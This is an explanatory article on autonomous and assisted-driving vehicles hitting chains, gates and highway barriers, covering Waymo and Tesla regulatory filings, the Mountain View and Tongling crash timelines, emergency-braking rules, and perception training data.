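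On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The company attributes the entries to "unusual circumstances" and says it is still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of November the only remedy in place was to keep the cars off freeways.

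### Keeping the cars off certain roads

An operating restriction works immediately, even if the cause is still unknown. Waymo had used one in June too. NHTSA's letter to the company, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), records that Waymo limited freeway driving while engineers worked on the software.

Flooded roads led to a similar step in May 2026, when Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas, according to CBS News. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. Here too, the cars detected the hazard but gave it too little weight.

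Freeways are easy to restrict because they are few and clearly defined. Waymo could not have excluded every entrance with a chain, since it did not know where owners would hang one. It could have excluded all private parking lots, but it would then have dropped some passengers farther from the door. Keeping cars off freeways also makes trips take longer and means more miles on city streets, where the cars meet more pedestrians and can still come across coned-off lanes.

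The main difficulty is deciding when to lift the restriction. After the April entries, Waymo limited freeway driving only until it had put "operational mitigations" in place, and seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May. The next restriction was to last until the company had identified and addressed the root causes. It ended in June, and cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. In California the DMV now decides, and it told CBS News that Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles.

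Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is a reasonable way to collect that evidence. How much it needs depends on the failure rate the DMV will accept. If cars pass n independent closures without entering any, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they would have to pass about 3,000 closures without a mistake. The closures would need to be different, because seven cars running the same software at the same row of cones amount to little more than one test.

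## Tesla's camera-only cars in parking lots

Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they still hit chains and gates. Tesla's newer cars rely on cameras alone. The company began dropping radar in 2021 and ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022, according to Electrek. Tesla's record in parking lots therefore bears on how much the extra sensors matter. It also includes an unusually detailed public account of a software fix.

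### Moving a car by phone

Most of that record concerns Actually Smart Summon, which drives a parked Tesla to its owner or to a point the owner picks on a map. The *Summon* chapter of Tesla's Model S owner's manual tells owners to use the feature only on private property, stay within about 85 m and watch the car throughout. The car moves only while the owner holds down a button in the phone app, and stops shortly after the owner lets go. Its top speed is 6 mph, according to InsideEVs. Summon is a Level 2 system, so the owner has to catch its mistakes from outside the car.

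*Tesla's Smart Summon Patent Describes How It Works* (Singh) explains a Tesla patent in which a neural network turns sensor data into a grid of the free space around the car. The planner scores possible paths, with penalties for sharp turns, changes between forward and reverse, and likely obstacles. The software keeps checking for collisions as the car moves.

NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24033, on 6 January 2025. At the time, the agency had one complaint and at least three media reports of Teslas using Actually Smart Summon hitting posts or parked vehicles, plus 12 complaints about an older version of the feature. The investigation covered about 2,585,000 vehicles. When NHTSA closed it on 3 April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with no injuries.

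The cars most often hit parking gates, vehicles parked next to them and short bollards, though NHTSA gives no figure for each. It says almost all the incidents happened because the system or the user failed to fully detect the surroundings or respond properly to them, typically early in a session. This explanation is about as broad as Waymo's for its own collisions with chains and gates, but NHTSA adds that the app did not show users everything around the car. They therefore could not always tell that it was about to hit something, for instance while reversing close to a kerb.

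The limited view probably mattered more than the delay in stopping, because an owner whose screen does not show a bollard has no reason to let go of the button. Suppose a car starts from rest 1 m from a bollard and accelerates at 0.5 m/s², which would bring it to the bollard in two seconds. If the owner notices at once and the brakes act 1.3 seconds after the car sets off, it stops about half a metre short.

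Tesla warns in the manual that the cameras have blind spots near the front fenders and that the car cannot detect "very narrow" obstacles. Stored data could help with some of the obstacles the cameras miss, because the car may have recorded the bollard while parking. The patent includes loading a grid saved when the car parked, but it does not show whether Tesla's current software does this.

NHTSA describes three crashes in more detail. In two of them, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, Summon did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. In the third, a car failed to yield to a gate arm blocking a garage exit. None of the three users stopped the car.

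### What the six updates changed

Tesla sent six software updates to the affected cars during 2025. A change log in NHTSA's public file describes each one. Two pairs of updates have identical descriptions, so the six contain four distinct changes.

| Sent to cars | Update | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 578998 and 579185 | Switches off an extra camera-blockage detector near closed garage doors, indoors and in tunnels |
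| 20 and 30 January | 578752 and 580322 | Makes the front camera's visibility checks stricter for Summon |
| 6 February | 578839 | Installs a more detailed occupancy network |
| 11 September or 20 November | 580514 | Makes the car respond to occupied space that a separate network identifies as a gate |

The detector that Tesla switched off probably raised false alarms. It used OpenCV, a library of image-processing routines. A simple routine might look for images with little detail, which would catch a lens covered in snow but also a plain garage door just in front of the car. Summon could then fail to move the car even though its cameras were clean. In those places Tesla now relies on other blockage checks. NHTSA's closing document describes the change as an improvement in blockage detection, but the change alone would not have prevented the crashes in the snow.

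The stricter checks later that month address those crashes. According to the change log, they reduce false negatives, cases in which the software misses a blockage caused by snow or condensation. In such cases, a network that receives a white image may report empty space instead of a blocked view. Stricter checks also stop some cars whose view is good enough, but for Summon this is a minor inconvenience because the owner can walk to the car.

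The February update changed how the software represents obstacles. An occupancy model predicts which parts of space are filled, whatever fills them. The new model is listed in the change log as "SDF 11.7". SDF probably stands for signed distance field, which gives the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface, with negative values inside objects. *SelfOcc*, a research paper on camera-only driving, also uses this representation. In December 2023, Tesla's Autopilot director, Ashok Elluswamy, had described a high-resolution parking display built in a similar way, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot director confirms High Fidelity Park Assist*.

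A distance field can help with thin objects such as gate arms. Suppose the software checks points 20 cm apart, and an arm 8 cm thick lies midway between two of them. Neither point is inside the arm, so a yes-or-no check misses it. A distance field gives 6 cm at both points, and a planner that requires 30 cm of clearance rejects the path. As the arm drops, the distances along the car's path also shrink, which could give the planner time to react before the arm blocks the way. This only works if the network detects the arm in the images. The change log lists a general improvement, most noticeable with moving gates, but gives no numbers.

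The last update is about identifying the object that fills a space. A planner may ignore faint or uncertain obstacles to avoid braking for false positives. If a separate object detector recognises a gate in the same place, that would justify stopping. The label could also indicate that the obstacle may move, which would make waiting better than steering around it.

Although the two networks are separate, they presumably use the same cameras, so darkness or a dirty lens can cause errors in both at once. The gate detector would also be little help in detecting a chain unless Tesla had trained it on chains.

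The sources give different dates for this update. The change log lists 11 September for existing cars and 20 November for new ones, while the closing document lists 20 November for existing cars. Tesla was also working on how its general driving software handles gates. The release notes for version 14 of Full Self-Driving, which Electrek (2025) published in October, list "improved handling for static and dynamic gates".

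### Whether the updates worked

Tesla's change log is more specific than anything Waymo has published about its repair for chains and gates, because it identifies the parts of the software that changed. But it is no better as evidence that the changes worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) asked Tesla for the expected and actual reduction in crash rate from each update, and the public log contains neither.

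Tesla kept much of the relevant data private. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter sent in February, covers the number and duration of Summon sessions and the distance driven. In March Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the company's assessment of the alleged defect, and in April it made the same request for its testing methods. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information.

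NHTSA disclosed that there had been "millions" of sessions and that a fraction of 1% led to an incident. With two million sessions, 159 incidents would be one in about 12,600. But most sessions probably involve no gate. If one session in 500 involved a gate, and a third of the incidents were collisions with gates, the cars would have hit about one gate in every 75 they met. Those two proportions are invented, but they show that the collision rate at gates could be high even if the incident rate per session is low.

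The updates also address some causes of the crashes more than others. Four of the six deal with blocked cameras, which NHTSA linked to only two crashes. None gives the user a fuller view in the app, although NHTSA identified the limited view as a factor in many more crashes. The February update may also have helped with bollards and parked cars, since the new occupancy network was meant to work better in general.

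NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon because incidents were rare and minor, and it did not order a recall. In its closing document, the agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that the agency found the updates adequate, which is a less cautious conclusion than the one in the closing document.

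### A chain in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin also drive with cameras alone, but Tesla reports them to NHTSA as automated driving systems. In September 2025 one of them waited in a centre turn lane for oncoming traffic to clear, turned left into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11687* gives the time as 1:25 a.m. A safety monitor and one passenger were in the car, and nobody was reported hurt. The report gives no cause.

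A weak sensor signal is a plausible explanation here, unlike in Waymo's chain collisions. At that hour the cameras depended on headlights and street lamps, and because the car was turning, its headlights would have lit the entrance late. At 6 mph, the last 30° of a turn with an 8 m radius cover 4.2 m and take about 1.6 seconds. The car needed about 2.2 m to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². It had room to stop, but the software had little time to gather evidence of a thin, dark line.

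The chain may also have been well lit and clear in the images, and the software may have discarded it or misjudged its distance. The safety monitor did not prevent the collision either, which might mean that the chain was hard to see, but people also react more slowly when they are watching a car drive itself than when they are driving.

Until 2026 Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces all of them up to March 2026. Besides hitting the chain, cars driven by the automated system clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into a street, backed into a wooden pole after meeting a blocked alley, reversed into a kerb and scraped a parked tow truck with a mirror. Another car, with a punctured tyre, touched a kerb while pulling over, though this may not have been a detection failure.

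One other robotaxi hit a metal fence and another hit a construction barricade while remote operators were driving them, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In both cases the automated system had stopped before the operator took over, so these crashes are evidence about remote driving, not about the car's perception.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

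Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that lidar and radar make a car less safe because of what he calls "sensor contention". "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in August 2025, according to Teslarati. He also claimed that Tesla's cars became safer after the company focused on cameras. Teslarati's article includes no data for that claim, and Electrek reports that Tesla's engineers had tried to persuade him to keep radar.

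Adding lidar to a camera-only car could make it more likely to hit a chain if the developer, to keep the ride smooth, has the car brake only when both sensors report one. Suppose the camera misses one chain in ten, the lidar misses one in 20, and each falsely reports a chain at one clear entrance in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, a car that brakes when either sensor reports a chain misses only one chain in 200, but it brakes falsely about twice as often as with one sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false braking, but the car then misses about one chain in seven, which is worse than with the camera alone.

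Disagreement between sensors is only one argument for Tesla's camera-only design. People drive with their eyes, and a chain 5 m away can be several pixels thick in a camera image. If the software fails to use information already in the image, better software may help more than another sensor. With only cameras, the developer also does not have to align and calibrate different kinds of sensor.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he said that weak sensing makes progress level off too early for a car meant to be much safer than people. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes him as saying that the different sensors are "not backups to each other". Each measures something the others measure badly. Lidar supplies its own light and measures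 distance directly, which a camera can't do when it faces a level chain at night.

That is also the best reply to Musk's question. Neither sensor has to be trusted over the other every time, because a network trained on both can learn to give lidar more weight in the dark and cameras more weight when the colour of a light matters. Musk had also claimed that disagreement between sensors kept Waymo's cars off highways, but newscontroller's *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025) points out that Waymo opened freeway rides to some users three months later. No filing attributes Waymo's later trouble with closed freeway lanes to sensors that disagreed.

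Tesla's camera-only cars also have false positives. Tessie's *Version 2025.14.9*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, lists false braking in parking lots and blocked cameras among the problems still to be improved. NHTSA's separate investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Electrek. Lidar and radar could help where glare blinds a camera, though snow can also cover a lidar's window.

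Outside support for lidar comes mostly from companies with a stake in the matter. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that all his company's partners combine the three sensors and that solid-state lidar costs $500, which weakens the argument that lidar is too expensive. But he also said that cameras alone might reach superhuman safety "at some point in the future", according to Asianet Newsable.

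Collisions with chains are only weak evidence for or against lidar. In September 2025, a Waymo car with five lidars and a Tesla with none both hit chains at parking lots in Austin, at 8 and 6 mph respectively. Lidar is not enough to prevent such a collision, because a later stage of the software can still miss a chain that the lidar detected. But lidar may still help cars avoid other chains, since crash reports don't record the collisions it prevents.

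A fairer test would keep everything except lidar the same. Waymo could replay recordings of its cars approaching chains through a version of its software trained without lidar, and count how many more chains that version missed. It could also vary the light and the thickness of the chain. Waymo has not published such a test for chains, nor has Tesla published one with lidar added.

Electrek suggests that ultrasonic sensors and radar might have helped Tesla's robotaxis. That is plausible for the pole, because the car was reversing at 1 mph. It is less plausible for the hitch and the tow truck, which the cars touched with their mirrors. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, ultrasonic sensors sit in the bumpers and typically do not cover a car's sides. They might also have missed the chain. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, a manual chapter that also covers cars with ultrasonic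 sensors, already warned that Summon could not detect very narrow obstacles.

### Why the counts do not give comparable rates

Tesla's 159 Summon incidents and Waymo's 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers were counted differently. NHTSA compiled the Summon figure from complaints to Tesla and to the agency, so it omits incidents that owners reported to neither. It also includes collisions with parked cars, which Waymo's figure excludes. Waymo has to report most contacts that damage an object. When the Summon investigation opened, Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the Standing General Order, which covers publicly accessible roads.

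A Summon session is a short trip within a parking lot, where gates and bollards are common, while most of Waymo's miles are on streets. The owner can also stop a car using Summon, and alert owners will have prevented some collisions that a driverless car would have had. Dividing Tesla's count by sessions and Waymo's by miles would produce rates that can't be compared.

Tesla's robotaxis are closer to Waymo's cars, but they had safety monitors, and only one of their 17 crashes involved a chain. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of chain crashes runs from 0.03 to 5.6. Even if the exact mileage were known, the interval for the rate of chain crashes would span a factor of about 200.

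Electrek also puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, and treats this as support for Dolgov's view. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the sensors from other causes. In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while it was stopped or moving very slowly, and lidar would have done little to prevent that.

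## Highway barriers hit under driver assistance

Hitting a chain in a parking lot usually damages only the car and the chain, but hitting a barrier at highway speed can kill people. Second-by-second timelines are available for two fatal crashes, one in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 and the other near Tongling, in China's Anhui province, in March 2025. In both, a driver assistance system was engaged shortly before the impact.

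### Mountain View, 2018

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a man was driving to work on US Highway 101 in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on. An exit lane split off to the left of his lane. A gore, the triangle of pavement between two diverging lanes, ran for 192 m and ended at a crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), which reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from data stored in the car.

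| Time before impact | Distance to the cushion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | More than 170 m | The car follows another vehicle at about 65 mph, 25 m behind it |
| 5.9 seconds | 171 m | Autopilot steers left, towards the gore |
| 3.9 seconds | 114 m | The car is fully inside the gore, no longer detects a vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate from 62 mph |
| 0 | 0 | The car hits the cushion at 71 mph |

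The car gave no collision warning, and its automatic emergency braking did not activate. The driver did not brake or steer away, and he died in hospital that afternoon.

Autopilot made the first error when it left its lane. It steered by lane markings, and the line on the right side of the gore was worn while the line on the left was clear. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost track of the lane or had followed the stronger left line. The sun was shining towards the front camera, but investigators who drove the route a few days later found only minor glare and could see the lines. The NTSB never established exactly why the error happened, but attributed it to limitations of the vision software.

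The same thing had probably happened at least twice before. Data from 27 February and 19 March show Autopilot steering left, apparently near this gore, and the driver steering back within two seconds. After the second incident he texted a friend that the car had "almost led me to hit the median again". He knew about the fault and corrected it easily when he was watching the road.

The car accelerated because the driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, and the system slowed the car only for a vehicle ahead. Once it no longer detected one, it began to return to the set speed, although the car was heading for a barrier.

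Emergency braking was the last protection, and the NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed it to detect a crash cushion. A crash cushion is large enough for sensors to detect in clear weather, so the software probably received a signal but did not brake in response.

The car had enough room to stop when it began to accelerate. It was 114 m away and, at 62 mph, needed about 78 m, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². On the path it took, its last chance to start an emergency stop came about 2.8 seconds before impact, when it was 83 m away.

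### The driver and the damaged cushion

A strategy game was open in the foreground on the driver's phone, and the phone's data use in the preceding minutes was consistent with online play. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him, although it could not tell from the data whether he was holding the phone.

Autopilot checked his attention by measuring the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel. On a divided highway at that speed, behind another vehicle, it allowed three minutes without detecting this force before its first visual alert. At 65 mph, a car travels more than 5 km in that time. The system had issued two visual alerts in the last 19 minutes of the drive, one of which escalated to a sound. But the hands-off period that ended in the crash had lasted only about six seconds, so no alert was due.

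The force on the wheel is also a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The NTSB called it an ineffective substitute for measuring attention and listed the car's weak monitoring as a contributing cause. It identified the probable cause as Autopilot's steering and the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance on the system.

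The road authorities contributed to the driver's death, though not to the collision itself. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius had hit the same cushion at more than 75 mph and crushed it, though its driver survived. Highway patrol policy required officers to report the damage to Caltrans, the state's transportation department, but they did not. Caltrans workers found the damage on 20 March and put out cones and a plastic barricade while a supervisor looked for a replacement cushion, but the barricade was lying on the ground on the morning of the Tesla crash.

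The NTSB concluded that a working cushion would most likely have saved the Tesla driver. The Prius crash is only one case, but it makes this conclusion convincing because it happened at the same spot and at a slightly higher speed. Vehicles had damaged this cushion at least 12 times since 2006, and another hit it two months after the Tesla did. Human drivers are therefore a poor safeguard there too, and leaving a crushed cushion in place for days is dangerous for any kind of car.

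Caltrans later painted chevrons in the gore. Tesla told investigators that the chevrons would not have changed how Autopilot behaved with the software the car was running, but might help newer versions distinguish a gore from a lane.

### Tongling, 2025

The second crash involved an SU7, an electric sedan made by the Chinese company Xiaomi. On the night of 29 March 2025, it was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui with Xiaomi's assisted driving feature, Navigate On Autopilot, switched on. Roadworks had closed part of the road, and traffic had to cross to the opposite side, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. The news agency AFP (2025) reported that the car hit a concrete barrier and three college students died.

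Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data, which CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) reproduces.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver's assistance feature becomes active at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car issues a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the steering wheel |
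| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and requests deceleration |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22° to the left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1° to the right and the brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

Xiaomi estimated the speed at impact as 97 km/h (60 mph). Its timeline lists no automatic emergency braking.

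On these figures, the car warned the driver two to four seconds before impact, or roughly 60 to 120 m from the barrier. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 87 m at a deceleration of 6 m/s². A driver who needs one second to react travels another 32 m before braking, for a total of 119 m. Even with four seconds' warning, an alert driver who braked hard could barely have stopped in time.

Braking harder would still have reduced the force of the crash. If the impact came three seconds after the warning, braking at 6 m/s² from the takeover would have cut the speed at impact to about 65 km/h and the crash energy by more than half. The driver could also have steered clear, but would have had to find the open route within a second or two, at night.

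The car's software detected something, because it warned of an obstacle. It may have detected the barrier late, or detected it earlier but waited to be more certain before acting. It may also have missed the diversion leading up to the barrier, much as Waymo's cars missed the closures on the ramps they entered. Traffic had to change sides before reaching the barrier, and software that had recognised this would have slowed down or handed control to the driver sooner.

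The driver was in control at the moment of impact, as Xiaomi said, but this has limited relevance because the assistance feature had chosen the speed and had given up control no more than about three seconds earlier. NHTSA's crash-reporting order more sensibly covers crashes in which the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

Unlike the driver in Mountain View, this driver reacted within about a second of the warning. The two earlier alerts suggest some inattention during the drive, but the second came more than seven minutes before the crash. Shine's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* adds that the driver was not the registered owner, and someone who rarely drove the car might have had little practice with its warnings.

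All the technical figures come from Xiaomi, which has an obvious interest in how people read them. Xiaomi said the police were investigating, according to Fortune (2025), and Jiemian reported that the Tongling authorities had set up a special team. Xiaomi's data are not enough to determine the road authority's part in the crash, which depends on what signs, lights and cones stood before the barrier and how far ahead of it they began.

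### What speed changes

A car approaching a chain at 5 mph can delay braking until its software has detected the chain with near certainty. At 70 mph, the software has to decide whether to brake while the barrier is still about 80 m away, using a small patch of the camera image and the kind of stationary radar returns that developers have long suppressed.

Speed also affects whether braking or swerving remains possible for longer. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. To move sideways by a distance y with a lateral acceleration a, it needs v√(2y/a). The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. The table assumes braking at 6 m/s² and a swerve of 2 m at 4 m/s², with no delay before either.

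| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.7 m | 4.5 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 13 m |
| 50 mph | 42 m | 22 m |
| 70 mph | 82 m | 31 m |

At 70 mph, a driver who is 60 m from a barrier can no longer stop but can still steer around it. Emergency braking that begins at 82 m will sometimes interrupt a driver who has seen the barrier and is about to change lanes. A common design avoids this by waiting until a swerve is no longer possible. But a car that starts braking 31 m from a barrier at 70 mph still hits it at about 55 mph. This braking reduces the crash energy by 38%, which may not be enough to save lives.

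Curves make early braking even harder. If a car is on a bend with a radius of 500 m and a guardrail runs 3 m outside its path, the guardrail is about 55 m straight ahead. That is well within the stopping distance at 70 mph, although the car will follow the bend and never touch the guardrail. The software has to predict the car's path accurately to distinguish this guardrail from a barrier that is in the way.

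Existing systems do sometimes brake when nothing is in the way. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* (2026) reports that truck drivers told regulators of false braking for guardrails on curves and for the shadows of overpasses. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The complaints concern heavy trucks, whose systems differ from those in cars, and they don't show how often false braking happens.

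A car that stops on a highway for no reason endangers whoever is behind it. The Tesla in Mountain View was following another vehicle at 65 mph with a gap of 25 m. If that vehicle had braked to a stop at 6 m/s², and the driver behind had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked equally hard, avoiding a collision would have required a gap of about 44 m. If the vehicle ahead had braked for only one second and then held its lower speed, the gap would have shrunk by about 9 m, to 16 m, and the two would not have collided.

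The duration of the braking therefore matters as much as the decision to brake. Software can respond to weak evidence with a warning and short or gentle braking, then brake fully if the next half-second of data confirms the obstacle. Xiaomi's system seems to have started this way, with an alert and a request to decelerate. But a graded response works only if it starts early enough to leave room for full braking, and at Tongling it started when there was hardly any room left.

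### What emergency braking is designed and tested to detect

Automatic emergency braking is separate from the system that keeps a car in its lane, and it can work when driver assistance is off. In 2018, Tesla's version was designed to detect slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. Most manufacturers designed theirs similarly, according to the NTSB, and official tests gave them little reason to do more.

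At the time of the NTSB report, NHTSA's consumer tests went up to 45 mph and used only vehicles as targets. The car in Mountain View was travelling at 71 mph and hit an object that was not a vehicle, so the tests covered neither its speed nor the object. Euro NCAP, the European equivalent, tested at up to 50 mph, still far below the speed of the crash, but also used targets that represented pedestrians and cyclists. It counted the results towards a car's overall safety rating, whereas NHTSA only listed the systems that met its criteria as recommended. The European programme therefore gave manufacturers a stronger incentive to improve.

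Driver assistance systems can fail to brake even when the obstacle is a vehicle. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot was following another car in Culver City, California. When that car changed lanes to avoid a fire truck parked diagonally across the lane, the Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph. The collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, when the Tesla was about 7 m away, and the emergency braking did not activate. The NTSB also investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es under partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one of them in San Antonio, Texas, shortly before 10 p.m.

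After Mountain View, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA extend its tests to common highway obstacles, including traffic safety hardware such as crash cushions. The next major US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires emergency braking on new light vehicles and raises the test speeds, but it covers only braking for vehicles and pedestrians.

The standard requires the brakes to activate for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The car has to avoid contact with a vehicle ahead only at speeds up to 62 mph. Stopping from that speed still takes nearly twice the braking distance needed at 45 mph. Carmakers call the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and have asked a court to overturn the rule (Shepardson, 2025, *NHTSA Agrees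 to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*).

Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the standard also limits false activation. One established test for this uses a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate reflects radar strongly, but a car can safely drive over it, so a system that brakes hard for it fails the test.

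These requirements are sensible, but together they encourage manufacturers to build systems that brake only for objects the software classifies as vehicles or people, because that is the easiest way to stop for a vehicle and ignore a steel plate. Such a system could pass every test and still drive into a crash cushion at full speed. A manufacturer that designed its system to brake for barriers would risk more false braking and get no credit under the standard.

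A useful barrier test would have to measure both failure to brake for a barrier and unnecessary braking. Cars could approach a soft replica of a crash cushion at 45, 60 and 70 mph, by day and at night, with and without a vehicle ahead that changes lanes at the last moment. The same cars would then drive past a guardrail on a curve at the same speeds. A system that stopped for the replica but also braked for the guardrail would not be ready for the road.

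### A deadline that may move to 2031

Even the tests with vehicles and pedestrians are proving difficult. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) only proposes moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The court case was on hold in the spring (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

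NHTSA bases the proposal partly on preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The announcement does not give the number of cars tested or the failure rate. The car at Tongling was also travelling fast at night. If current systems struggle to stop for a vehicle in those conditions, there is little reason to rely on them to stop for a concrete barrier, which they may not be designed to brake for at all.

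Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, and found it odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars. The criticism has some merit, because a fixed deadline pushes manufacturers to solve the problem. NHTSA replies that manufacturers choose designs years ahead, and that cars unable to meet the standard in 2029 would be barred from sale. It has also asked for data on false braking and its dangers, which would help determine whether barriers could become test targets too.

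For now, the driver is the main protection against highway barriers, and the rules for keeping drivers attentive are even weaker. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists no performance standards for partial automation or driver-monitoring systems. Better monitoring might well have saved the driver in Mountain View, who had nearly six seconds after the car left its lane. It would have helped much less at Tongling unless it had made the driver look up before the car's warning.

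## Experiments with obstacles the detector was never taught

Emergency braking that responds only to vehicles and people relies on a closed-set detector with very few classes. The perception software in self-driving cars usually has more classes, but it can still have none for the object ahead. When researchers put a chair on a road, such software may label it as a vehicle or even as part of the road.

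### What training rewards

Training starts with recordings in which people have labelled objects or individual lidar points with a class. For each point, the network calculates one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is usually −log p for the correct class. The loss is 0.69 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 50%, and 0.01 if the probability is 99%. So this loss rewards confidence in the listed classes but not doubt about an object that isn't on the list.

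Suppose the lidar points on a chain get logits of 3 for "road", 2 for "fence" and 1.5 for "pole", and very low logits for everything else. The probabilities are then 63%, 23% and 14%, and the software labels the chain as road. The label "fence" would also be wrong, but the car would probably stop for a fence.

Networks tend to label unfamiliar objects as one of the common classes. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* that roads and buildings account for most lidar points, and that a network trained on such uneven data favours them. Detectors that draw boxes around objects are also usually trained to treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background. If the recordings contain 500 unlabelled chains, training rewards the detector for ignoring them.

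Networks have mislabelled unfamiliar objects both as road surface and as objects they know. Li and colleagues show a network labelling an armchair on the road as road surface, so a car might drive into it. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) shows another network labelling a chair as a vehicle with high confidence, but a car would still stop for it.

### Barriers in the class lists

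Many researchers train detectors on nuScenes, a public set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes* (2019) lists 23 classes, including "barrier", but none for chains or gate arms.

The barrier class probably does not cover parking barriers either. The survey *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) lists the class as "Temporary Traffic Barrier", which suggests the barriers that crews put up at roadworks.

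For its detection task, nuScenes merges similar classes and drops those with fewer than 10,000 labels, which leaves ten. These include barriers and cones but not debris, animals or objects that people push or pull. The tracking task also drops barriers and cones because they are mostly static. A model trained on the tracking task would therefore not learn how a gate arm moves, even if the arm were labeled as a barrier.

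The table gives label counts from nuImages, a related set of camera images. The counts come from *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023), which merged some of the classes.

| Class | Labels in the training images | Labels per 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 202,947 | 1,000 |
| Pedestrian | 135,870 | 669 |
| Barrier | 70,112 | 345 |
| Traffic cone | 69,016 | 340 |
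| Truck | 29,456 | 145 |
| Debris and pushable objects | 5,491 | 27 |
| Chain or gate arm | No class | – |

The paper left out animals because they were so rare. The distribution of labels is long-tailed, meaning that a few classes account for most of the labels and many others have very few. Barriers and cones are well represented, so a detector trained on these images should recognise a single cone easily. Chains and gate arms are not among the labelled classes.

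Another common list, from a set of labelled lidar scans called SemanticKITTI, has 19 classes. It includes "fence" and "pole" but no barrier, chain or gate. SemanticKITTI also has catch-all labels for other objects and structures, but researchers usually exclude these from both training and scoring. If annotators put a parking gate under one of these labels, the network doesn't learn to recognize it, and missing it doesn't lower the network's score.

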